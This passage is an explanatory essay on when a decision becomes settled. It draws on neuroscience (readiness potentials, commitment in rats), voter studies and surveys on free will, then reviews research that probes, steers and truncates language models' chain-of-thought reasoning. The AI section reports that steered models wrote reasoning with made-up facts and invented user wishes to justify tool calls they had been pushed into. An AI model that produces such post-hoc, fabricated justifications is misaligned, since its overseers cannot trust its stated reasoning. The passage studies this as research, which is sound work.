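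The start of the readiness potential isn't clearly a commitment point either. The equipment stored a recording only when a movement triggered it, so the experiment can't show how often the same build-up occurred without a movement. Averaging can also hide differences in when the build-up began. If it began 800 ms before half of the movements and 300 ms before the rest, the average would start to rise at 800 ms.

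### Noise that crosses a threshold

In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed a different explanation of the build-up. The review *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* describes how they adapted a kind of model in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold. A student flicking her wrist for no reason has no evidence to accumulate, so in their version random fluctuations take its place:

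1. Because she has agreed to move at some point, there is a weak, steady push towards moving.
2. Her brain activity also drifts up and down at random.
3. When the push and the drift together cross a threshold, she moves.
4. Researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average them. Each recording ends with a crossing, so activity was usually rising just beforehand, and the average shows a smooth climb.

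A rise in average brain activity before people move doesn't show that they were already preparing to move. The sea at a harbour wall would also show an average rise if someone measured only the seconds before a wave came over the top. On this account, the decision to move comes when activity crosses the threshold, roughly 150 ms before the movement, which is close to when people say they first wanted to move.

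Schurger's team tested the idea in a second experiment, which *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes. People pressed a button, sometimes at will and sometimes in response to a sound they couldn't predict. When they responded quickly, a slow build-up had often begun well before the sound. Since they couldn't predict the sound, they can't have been preparing for it, so the drift had probably just brought them closer to the threshold.

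Random drift may not be the whole explanation. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, let people skip ahead while they waited for a target to appear on a screen, and compared these skips with instructed ones. Brain activity became less variable across trials before the self-initiated skips, which suggests some consistent preparation. Models like Schurger's can reproduce this, but only if we also assume that the noise shrinks before the movement.

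Even if a readiness potential is only drift, it can help to predict a movement. But the drift could go down again, in which case the person wouldn't move. The fluctuations are random in the model, but earlier events may have determined every one of them, so this randomness doesn't imply that another outcome was metaphysically open.

### Choices with something at stake

Choosing when to flick a wrist is more like picking a tin of tomatoes than choosing a job. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) compared arbitrary choices with deliberate ones. They showed people pairs of non-profit organisations and asked them to press a button for one. In the deliberate trials, the choice could bring the preferred organisation $1,000. In the arbitrary trials, both organisations would get the same amount whichever button the person pressed.

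The usual readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but not before the deliberate ones, although people made both with the same kind of button press. This fits the view that noise determines the choice when a person has no reason to prefer either option, and that the person's values determine it when something is at stake.

This result makes it risky to draw conclusions about Mara from Libet's students. But the absence of one signal doesn't show that people decide consciously or late. Other brain activity may settle a deliberate choice before the person is aware of it, and detecting that activity would require a different measurement.

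### A commitment point in rats

Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, tried to find the moment of commitment in single trials. They trained rats to keep their noses in a central port while loudspeakers on the left and right played randomly timed clicks for 0.2 to 1 second. A rat then got water if it turned towards the side that had played more clicks. In the easiest trials, one side averaged 39 clicks a second and the other 1. In the hardest, the averages were 26 and 14.

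The researchers recorded from parts of the brain involved in choosing and moving in 12 rats, with an average of 318 neurons per probe in each session. They first used a neural network to describe how the activity changed from moment to moment, without assuming any theory of decisions. They found two phases. Early on, each click pushed the activity towards one side or the other. Later, the clicks had little effect, and the activity kept changing in a new direction without them.

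To estimate when the change happened in each trial, they built a simpler model:

1. A running tally moves one way with each left click and the other way with each right click, with some random noise.
2. When the tally reaches a bound on either side, it freezes, and later clicks no longer move it.
3. At the same moment, the way each neuron's firing reflects the tally changes.
4. The researchers fit the model to the recordings and choices from a session. They then use the clicks and the firing of all the neurons to estimate when the switch occurred in each trial.

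They could identify a commitment time in 34.7% of trials. It varied widely, and sometimes came a second or more before the rat moved.

If the rat had made up its mind at that moment, later clicks shouldn't affect which way it turned. To test this, Luo and colleagues needed enough clicks before and after the estimated time. They therefore used only the 9,397 of 55,057 trials in which the estimated time fell at least 0.2 seconds after the clicks began and at least 0.2 seconds before they ended. They lined these trials up at the estimated time and calculated how much the clicks at each moment influenced the choice. Clicks influenced the choice before the estimated time, but their influence dropped abruptly to zero afterwards.

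When the researchers aligned the trials to the first click instead, the influence changed smoothly, with no sudden drop. The rats became committed at different times, so averaging the trials blurred those moments together. Averaging may have hidden something similar in Libet's data.

This test isn't completely independent of the model, because the model already assumes that clicks stop counting at the bound, and the estimated times depend partly on the clicks. But the direction each rat turned was observed directly, and later clicks could have predicted it. Two other results also fit. The rats were less accurate in trials where the researchers couldn't find a commitment time, and a commitment time was easier to find when the evidence was stronger.

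Luo and colleagues can also separate commitment from preparation, which Libet couldn't do. Before a rat hears any clicks, its brain often starts preparing to turn one way because of what happened in earlier trials. The clicks can still change its choice, so at that stage the rat is only leaning that way and hasn't committed.

The strength of evidence needed for commitment may change during a trial. *How the dynamic interplay of cortico-basal ganglia-thalamic pathways shapes the time course* simulated a brain circuit in which the evidence needed for a choice fell as the circuit approached commitment. If real brains work like this, an animal could become committed partly because it has been deliberating for a while, much as Mara might settle for a job because noon is getting closer.

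The experiment gives good reason to think that evidence of a certain kind can stop affecting a decision fairly suddenly. It doesn't show that a rat can't reconsider, because one more click is very weak evidence. Mara was settled at eleven too, but a much better offer could still have made her think again. The rat's task also combines judging which side had more clicks with choosing where to turn, and the rat has only one thing to consider. It doesn't have to work out how much a shorter commute is worth, so its commitment point may tell us little about how people end an hour of weighing different kinds of reasons.

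### People who say they are undecided

In late 2007, residents of Vicenza in Italy were arguing about plans to enlarge a US military base. Galdi, Arcuri and Gawronski (2008), in *Automatic Mental Associations Predict Future Choices of Undecided Decision-Makers*, asked 129 of them whether they were for the plans, against them or undecided. The residents also answered ten questions about the likely consequences, then sorted pictures of the base and positive and negative words as fast as they could. Their speed and mistakes indicated whether they automatically associated the base with good or bad things. They repeated all three tasks a week later.

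All 96 people who had already decided gave the same answer the second time. Of the 33 who had been undecided, 9 now supported the enlargement, 10 opposed it and 14 were still undecided. Among these 33, automatic associations in the first week predicted the later answer, but stated beliefs didn't reliably do so. Among the decided people, the reverse was true. The difference between the groups was statistically significant for the associations but not for the beliefs, so the study doesn't show that beliefs are a worse predictor for undecided people than for decided ones.

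Galdi and colleagues conclude that people have sometimes "already made up their mind" without knowing it. But they explain the result by suggesting that associations bias how people select and interpret new information, which then leads them to a decision. If so, people's reading during the week, though biased, still contributed to their choice, so they weren't yet committed by the standard used for the rats.

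The undecided residents also weren't doing what people do once they have made up their minds. Someone who privately reacts negatively to the base but hasn't started relying on an answer in her plans or arguments has only a leaning. Some of the 33 may have been hiding a settled opinion, but they would have known that they had already made up their minds.

Later studies have also made it seem less likely that association tests find hidden decisions. In an earlier Italian study, *Predicting the Vote* (2008), Arcuri, Castelli and colleagues had found that such a test predicted how undecided voters would vote a month later. They said these voters had "embryonic attitudes", a more cautious claim than saying they had decided. But Friese, Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Do Implicit Attitudes Predict Actual Voting Behavior Particularly for Undecided Voters?*, found the opposite pattern from Galdi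 in real elections in two countries. Tests of automatic attitudes predicted votes better for decided people than for undecided ones, and stated attitudes predicted votes better than the tests did in both groups.

Lundberg and Payne (2014) used a much larger sample in *Decisions among the Undecided*. Before the 2008 US presidential election, they tested 2,013 people who went on to vote for Obama or McCain. On each trial, participants saw a photograph of one of the candidates for 75 ms, then rated a Chinese character as pleasant or unpleasant. Ratings over many trials show which candidate a person automatically prefers. Stated attitudes alone correctly classified 87.9% of votes, automatic attitudes alone 78.1%, and both together 90.3%. Automatic attitudes were about equally predictive for confident and unconfident voters, although only 7.2% of the sample said they were "slightly sure" or "not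 sure at all" how they would vote.

Lundberg and Payne think people judge whether they have decided by their considered opinions and neglect their gut reactions. People who rated a candidate very positively or very negatively when asked were more confident of their vote, but those with strong automatic reactions weren't. So a voter who says "I'm undecided" may plausibly be leaving out something that will affect her vote. That doesn't make her statement false, since a gut reaction she hasn't taken into account hasn't settled anything for her.

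*Single-Target Implicit Association Tests (ST-IAT) Predict Voting Behavior* reports that, in Swiss referendums, an association test alone correctly classified 78.1% of undecided voters. But adding the test to their stated attitudes improved classification by only 1.2 percentage points. So a pollster could have learned most of what the test showed about undecided voters by asking them what they thought of the proposal.

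Even a much better predictor wouldn't show that these people had decided, just as her sister's confidence at nine o'clock doesn't show that Mara has. A researcher could test whether an undecided voter had secretly made up her mind by giving her strong new information against the side she leans towards. If she changed sides as readily as someone with no leaning, she probably hadn't decided. If she dismissed the information, that would be some evidence that she had, although a strong bias could have the same effect.

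### Whether choosing feels open

Other researchers ask what choosing feels like. Incompatibilists often say they can feel that more than one option is possible with everything else exactly as it is. Compatibilists such as John Stuart Mill have replied that when we imagine having chosen differently, we always imagine some difference beforehand, such as a stronger desire. Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2004), in *The Phenomenology of Free Will*, suspected that philosophers' theories were influencing their introspection, so they ran pilot surveys of other people.

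In one survey, participants imagined having made a tough decision and thinking "I could have chosen otherwise", then picked what they would mean by this. The options were that they could have chosen otherwise even if everything had been exactly the same, that they could have done so only if something had been different, or neither. Most picked the second, which is compatible with determinism.

Deery, Bedke and Nichols (2013) object in *Phenomenal Abilities* that this question was about a past decision, when the feeling of choosing had gone. They also object that tough decisions can mislead. When Martin Luther supposedly said that he could "do no other", he may have been expressing his commitment without denying that the decision was up to him. The participants may also not have understood what it means for everything to be exactly the same.

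In their own first study, people imagined sledging towards a fork in a snowy path. Of the 33 who finished the version set in the present, 31 agreed that it felt as if they could go either left or right. The researchers then explained determinism, calling it "causal completeness", tested whether people had understood it, and corrected those who hadn't. They then asked whether, if determinism were true, there would be "something mistaken" about how the decision had felt. In this and two further sets of studies, one of which used real choices, people tended to see their experience as incompatible with determinism.

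Their training may have encouraged this answer. They told people that if determinism is true, Barack Obama's choice of Joe Biden as his running mate "had to happen". To pass, participants had to agree that earlier events would make it the case that Obama "has to" decide to drink soda. Many compatibilists would want to know what "has to" means before agreeing. Anyone who kept answering "false" didn't reach the final question, so the study may have excluded some of the people most likely to find their experience compatible with determinism. But Nahmias and colleagues gave people no help with a difficult idea. Neither method is clearly better, and the answers seem to depend a lot on how researchers ask the question.

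Kapitan thought psychological evidence might settle whether deliberators have a hidden belief in undetermined choice. These surveys don't provide that evidence, because Deery and colleagues asked about a feeling, and people don't believe everything that seems to be so. A stick in water looks bent even to someone who knows it's straight. Caruso could likewise feel, while choosing a shirt, that nothing had fixed which one he would take, and still believe that something had.

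We can't learn from the surveys whether the options were metaphysically open either. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature fixed what each participant would feel when facing the choice and which answer she would tick, and the researchers would have collected the same data.

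## When a language model's answer becomes settled

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning looks like deliberation, as does Mara's phone call at eleven, when she has already made up her mind. The reasoning might produce the model's answer, or it might only rehearse one that was there from the start.

In this section, a language model's answer counts as settled at the point in its reasoning after which nothing it writes affects which answer it gives. Whether a trained system can decide anything at all is a separate question, which depends on how it compares its options. The definition is close to the commitment point that Luo and colleagues looked for in rats, but researchers can examine a model much more closely than a rat. They can record every number it computes, restart it partway through its reasoning, and change one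 thing while keeping the rest the same.

### Probes, steering and truncation

For each token it processes, a model computes a long list of numbers, which it updates at each of several dozen layers. These numbers are its activations. To read an answer from them, researchers train a simple classifier called a probe:

1. They run the model on many questions and record its activations at a chosen point, such as just before the reasoning begins.
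2. They label each recording with the answer the model went on to give.
3. They train the probe to predict the label from the recording. Usually it just multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.
4. They test it on questions they left out of the training.

For choices between two options, researchers often report a probe's AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random case that ended one way than to a random case that ended the other way. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

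A probe can find information that the model never uses, so researchers use steering to test whether the information affects the model's choice. They average the activations that came before one choice, subtract the average for the other choice, and add a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it runs. If the model then chooses differently, the activations they changed affect its choice.

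In truncation, researchers cut the chain of thought short, insert the marker that normally ends the reasoning, and let the model answer immediately. Repeating this after every sentence shows what the model would have answered at each stage. The method doesn't require looking inside the model.

An answer is **decodable** if a probe can read it from the activations, and **predictable** if any evidence allows a good forecast of it. A decodable answer is therefore predictable, but an answer can be either without being settled. Mara's sister could predict Mara's choice at nine, when Mara was still torn. An answer could also be settled without being decodable, if the model stores it in a form the probe can't read.

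### Choices that show up before the reasoning

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how models choose between calling a tool, such as a weather service, and replying without one. They tested two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two collections of requests. Before the models had written any reasoning, the best probes for predicting the choice scored above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and collection, and above 0.95 in three. The scores dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and were close to 1 by the end. The early probe agreed with the one at the end more than 80% of the time.

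The researchers then steered each model on 100 requests in each direction. The table shows how often the strongest steering reversed the choice when the models reasoned first.

| Model and requests | From calling a tool to not calling one | From not calling a tool to calling one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
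| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

(The paper's abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%, but the lowest figure at the strongest setting is 11%.) Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed nothing, so the effect doesn't come merely from disturbing the model.

When steering changed the choice, the reasoning often justified the new choice. In one example, a user says "play baby Shark", and the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explains that it can't play songs. When steered towards calling a tool, it again notes that the tool only adjusts the volume, but concludes that it should set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified the changes in reasoning, and they agreed on 58 of the cases in which Qwen3-4B switched to calling a tool on When2Call. In 53 of these, the reasoning included made-up facts, settings or user wishes that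 supported the call. In the other 5, it acknowledged a problem but dismissed it.

So a chain of thought can justify a choice that has another cause, but this doesn't show that the unsteered choice was settled before the reasoning began. Esakkiraja and colleagues calculated the steering direction from activations before the reasoning, but they kept adding it while the model wrote, so it may have worked by shifting the reasoning slightly at every token. Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer towards a tool on When2Call when it reasoned (62%) than when it answered immediately (29%). This doubling would be surprising if the reasoning were only commentary on a settled choice.

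In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) truncated the reasoning after every sentence, recorded the answer each time, and looked for the last point at which it changed. Answers sometimes changed for a sentence or two and then changed back, so the researchers also calculated smoothed results, in which a new answer counts only once it has lasted for several sentences. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B gave the same answer at every truncation point, including the one before any reasoning.

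| Task | Same answer throughout | Same answer after smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool from a list | 97.7% | 98.8% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% | 67.0% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 63.0% |
| Maths problems with a numerical answer | 19.4% | 23.5% |

Datta and colleagues report that answers change in only 32% of queries. Weighting the tasks by sample size gives about 37% without smoothing and 31% with it, so the 32% seems to rely on the smoothed answers. It also obscures a large difference between tasks, since the model almost never changed its choice of tool but changed its answer to about four in five maths problems.

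Qwen3-4B wrote another 760 tokens of reasoning on average after it last changed its answer. The researchers trained a probe to detect when the answer had stabilised. Stopping at that point could save about 500 tokens per query while losing less than 2% in accuracy, which could make models considerably cheaper to run.

However, they could identify the last change only in hindsight. An answer that didn't change again might still have changed if the reasoning had gone differently, just as a football team that takes the lead in the tenth minute and keeps it could still have lost. A match between the first and last answers also doesn't show that the reasoning had no effect on the final answer. A pupil may guess the answer to a sum correctly and still rely on her working when she writes down her final answer.

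### Answers that arrive late

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) got nearly the opposite result with another two-option choice. Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and had to either speak up, for instance to correct a mistake, or stay silent. A probe scored 0.664 before the reasoning, between 0.64 and 0.68 at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and 0.976 at the end.

They also trained a classifier on the words of the conversation alone, and it scored 0.631. So until the last quarter of the reasoning, the activations provided little information about the choice beyond what was already in the conversation. But they had only 196 examples, taken from short reconstructed excerpts. When they used complete conversations, the probe found a modest early signal beyond what the text provided.

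The kind of gap in each conversation, by contrast, was easier to identify early on. There were five kinds, including factual errors and undefined terms. A probe identified the kind about half the time before the reasoning but only about a third of the time by the end, while guessing would be right a fifth of the time. This fits a process in which the model first represents the situation and then works out what to do, although a probe can't show that the model uses either piece of information.

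On maths problems, the answer settles more gradually. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) had two versions of Qwen 2.5 solve 200 grade-school word problems each, and cut off the reasoning after each step. The table shows how often the models answered correctly.

| Reasoning before the answer | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen 2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| One step | 2% | 2% |
| Two steps | 14% | 8% |
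| Three steps | 27% | 14% |
| Four steps | 24% | 16% |
| All of it | 56% | 49% |

After one step, the smaller model already had the right answer to 3.5% of the problems it eventually got right, and the larger model to 4.1%. Each percentage represents only about four problems, and the confidence intervals reach 8.8% and 10.0%, so the true rates could be above 5%. Still, the models usually couldn't solve these problems without working through them, so in most cases the answer can't have been there at the start.

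Garcia's measure excludes the problems that the models got wrong, about half of the total. A model could settle on a wrong answer at the first step and keep it, and the measure wouldn't detect this.

Truncation can also change what it is supposed to measure. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B speaks up almost every time, including at 98.9% of the moments when it should stay silent. Mendi and Bent found that cutting its reasoning in half changed many of its choices. This doesn't establish that the missing half mattered, because neutral filler of the same length changed even more choices. Interrupting the reasoning had apparently pushed the model back towards speaking up. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought its choices closer to those it made with full reasoning, so the content had some influence, though a modest one.

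Another risk is that a model repeats an answer it finds in the text. Garcia gave models correct reasoning that ended with a wrong answer. Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong answer in all 200 cases, and the 3B version did so in 63% of 500 cases. Qwen 2.5-32B did so in only 1% of 100 cases. If a chain of thought mentions option B just before the cut, a small model may answer "B" for that reason alone. This could explain some of the brief flips that Datta and colleagues smoothed away.

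### Reading the coming word

Probes have a similar weakness. A model about to write "B" must have something in its activations that makes "B" the next word. A probe can detect this whether the model is about to give B as its answer or explain why B is wrong.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested this on made-up puzzles with several candidate answers. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of them with written reasoning. A probe that guessed would have found the final answer about 18% of the time.

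| Where the probe read the activations | How often it found the final answer |
|---|---|
| Before the reasoning | 17.8% |
| 16 tokens before the conclusion first names the answer | 18.2% |
| 4 tokens before | 39.3% |
| 1 token before | 85.7% |
| 2 tokens after | 38.9% |

The probe was probably detecting the word the model was about to write, rather than a settled answer. It would be strange for an answer to become settled one token before the model writes it and unsettled again two tokens later.

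To check, Han and colleagues chose points where the model was about to name a wrong candidate and hadn't yet named the right one. They trained one probe to identify the name that was coming next and another to identify the final answer. The first was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing, and the second only 22.1%, compared with 18.6% for guessing. The pattern was the same in Llama-3.1-8B, a model from a different developer, where the probes were right 86.7% and 24.0% of the time.

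The second probe was sensitive enough to detect an artificial trace of the final answer that the researchers planted in Qwen's activations, even at a tenth of full strength. But Qwen may store its answer in a different form, so the probe's failure to find it doesn't prove that the answer wasn't there.

In an exploratory test, researchers replaced the model's activations from just before one candidate's name with those from just before another's. The model then wrote the second name 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when they changed nothing. A model can therefore be about to write one name and still end with a different answer.

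This affects how to read the late rise that Mendi and Bent found. Their score of 0.976 comes from the end of the reasoning, just before the model outputs its choice, so the probe may have been detecting the upcoming word. Their stronger evidence is the lack of a clear earlier signal, though a different kind of probe might have found one. The early result on tool calls is less likely to reflect an upcoming word, because the model still had to write all its reasoning before it called a tool.

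Han and colleagues also report a counterexample to their own result. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects, and used probes that combine the activations from all the text so far. These probes predicted the final answer much better than the next option the model would mention. They beat always guessing the most common letter by 63 percentage points for the final answer and 23 for the next mention. Even before any option letter had appeared in the reasoning, the gain for the final answer was 40 points.

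The probe seems to have found the model's own answer, not just the correct one. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5%. This is good evidence that the model's activations can favour an answer long before it writes one. But a strong leaning that wasn't yet settled would give the same result, so this doesn't show when the answer became settled.

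The two experiments differed in the model, the questions, the probe and the points where the activations were read. The researchers tried to separate these factors by testing two models on both kinds of question. But on the puzzles, the probes for the next mention didn't train reliably, so it's still unknown which factor reversed the result.

### Predictable before it is worked out

Suppose someone asks a model which of Mara's jobs would leave her with more money each month. The hospital pays £2,400 and travel would cost £180. The school pays £2,250 and travel would cost £60. The model writes that the hospital leaves £2,400 − £180 = £2,220 and the school leaves £2,250 − £60 = £2,190, then answers "hospital".

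Suppose also that in 90% of questions like this one, the job with the higher salary still pays more after travel costs. A probe could then predict the model's answer 90% of the time before any reasoning, just by detecting which salary is higher. Truncating the reasoning might also make the answer look settled early. If the model has to answer immediately, "hospital" is a sensible guess, and the model might give that answer at every later cut too.

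Yet the reasoning may still produce the answer. Someone could test this by changing the £2,220 in the model's working to £2,120 and letting it continue. If the model then answers "school", its answer depended on that figure, just as the ambulance program's choice of route depended on its estimate for the tunnel. If it still answers "hospital", the answer may already have been settled before the working, though the model might also have redone the subtraction.

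A probe that is right 90% of the time may fail on exactly the questions where the reasoning matters most, which are those where the higher salary is misleading. For example, if travel to the hospital costs £260, the hospital job leaves only £2,140. The probe still predicts "hospital", but a model that does the sums will answer "school".

If the random draws are the same each time, the model will always answer the original question with "hospital". In that sense, its answer was predetermined before it wrote a word, and it was also predictable. But the answer wasn't settled, because it still depended on calculations that the model hadn't done.

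Predicting whether a model will answer correctly does not show that the model has settled on an answer. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025), a probe predicted whether Qwen3-8B would solve a maths problem after the model had written only four tokens of reasoning, with a score of 0.84. Part of this came from telling hard problems from easy ones, since the model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and only 32.1% of the hard ones. Within each group, the probe scored 0.77 and 0.72. David also stopped the model after 512 tokens, so the probe may partly have been predicting which solutions would be cut off.

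A teacher can often tell that a pupil will get a question wrong without knowing what the pupil will write. Similarly, the probe may detect that a problem is too hard for the model while many answers are still possible.

### Why the results differ

The studies looked for settlement in different tasks and by different signs.

| Study | What the model had to produce | Sign of settlement | When it appeared |
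|---|---|---|---|
| Esakkiraja and colleagues | A tool call or a reply without one | A probe predicts the choice, and steering changes it | Before the reasoning |
| Datta and colleagues | A tool, an option, a search query or a number | The answer stops changing when they cut the reasoning | Usually at the start for tools, much later for most maths problems |
| Mendi and Bent | A choice to speak or stay silent | A probe clearly beats a classifier that has only the text | In the last quarter of the reasoning |
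| Garcia | A number | The model gives the correct answer when he cuts the reasoning | Gradually, over several steps |
| Han and colleagues | The name of a candidate, or an option letter | A probe finds the final answer when the model isn't about to write it | Not detected on the puzzles, but before any option letter on the multiple-choice questions |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the tasks. To choose a tool, a model often only has to match a request to a description, while a word problem takes several calculations, each using the previous result. The best evidence comes from Datta and colleagues, who used the same model and method across tasks and still found that the share of answers that never changed ranged from 19% to 98%.

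The task can't be the whole explanation, since calling a tool and speaking up are both choices between acting and not acting. The comparison with a text-only classifier may matter more. In When2Call, some requests come with no tools and others with tools that don't fit. A classifier given only the text might also do very well on such requests, and then a high score before the reasoning wouldn't show that the model had chosen. Esakkiraja and colleagues don't include such a classifier in their main results. Mendi and Bent do, and they also compare conversations only within the same type, because a probe trained on a mixture could succeed just by distinguishing the types.

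The definitions differ too. If a model gives the same wrong number before, during and after its reasoning, Datta and colleagues count that as an early decision, while Garcia leaves it out. Early agreement is also more likely by chance when there are few options, since a guess between two options will match the model's eventual answer about half the time and a guessed number almost never will.

Most of these measurements come from models with between 3 and 9 billion parameters, and none comes from the most capable models now in use. Larger models might do more of the work before they write anything, which would make more of their answers available early. Qwen 2.5-32B was less easily swayed by a stray answer in the text, and other larger models might be too.

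### What a convincing test would need

A convincing test would have to show that the answer depends on the reasoning before some point and not after it. The rat experiment had this structure. For a language model, researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Choose questions on which the obvious guess and the worked-out answer often differ, and keep the ones that the model gets wrong.
2. Use a probe to estimate when the answer becomes settled. At each point, compare it with a classifier that has only the text and with a second probe for the next word.
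3. Restart the model many times from just before and just after the estimated moment, with different random draws. If the answers still vary widely afterwards, the estimate was too early.
4. Change a relevant step in the reasoning, such as the £2,220, at different points. As a comparison, make equally large changes to something irrelevant.
5. Alter the activations at a single point, then let the model continue without further interference.

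The last step needs a check that the method can change an answer at all. Han and colleagues tried to steer the final answer just before the model gave it and failed in all 400 cases, so they drew no conclusion from the experiment. Restarting the model also needs care, since identical answers may mean that the problem has an obvious solution, which the model works out afresh each time.

Researchers would also have to say in advance how strong a reason a settled answer must withstand, since even people reopen settled questions when given a good enough reason. A model that keeps its answer after a small correction but abandons it after a large one may have settled the question and then reopened it, or may never have settled it. To tell which, researchers could vary the size of the correction at each point. If the model settled its answer partway through, it should take a much larger correction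 to change the answer after that point than before.
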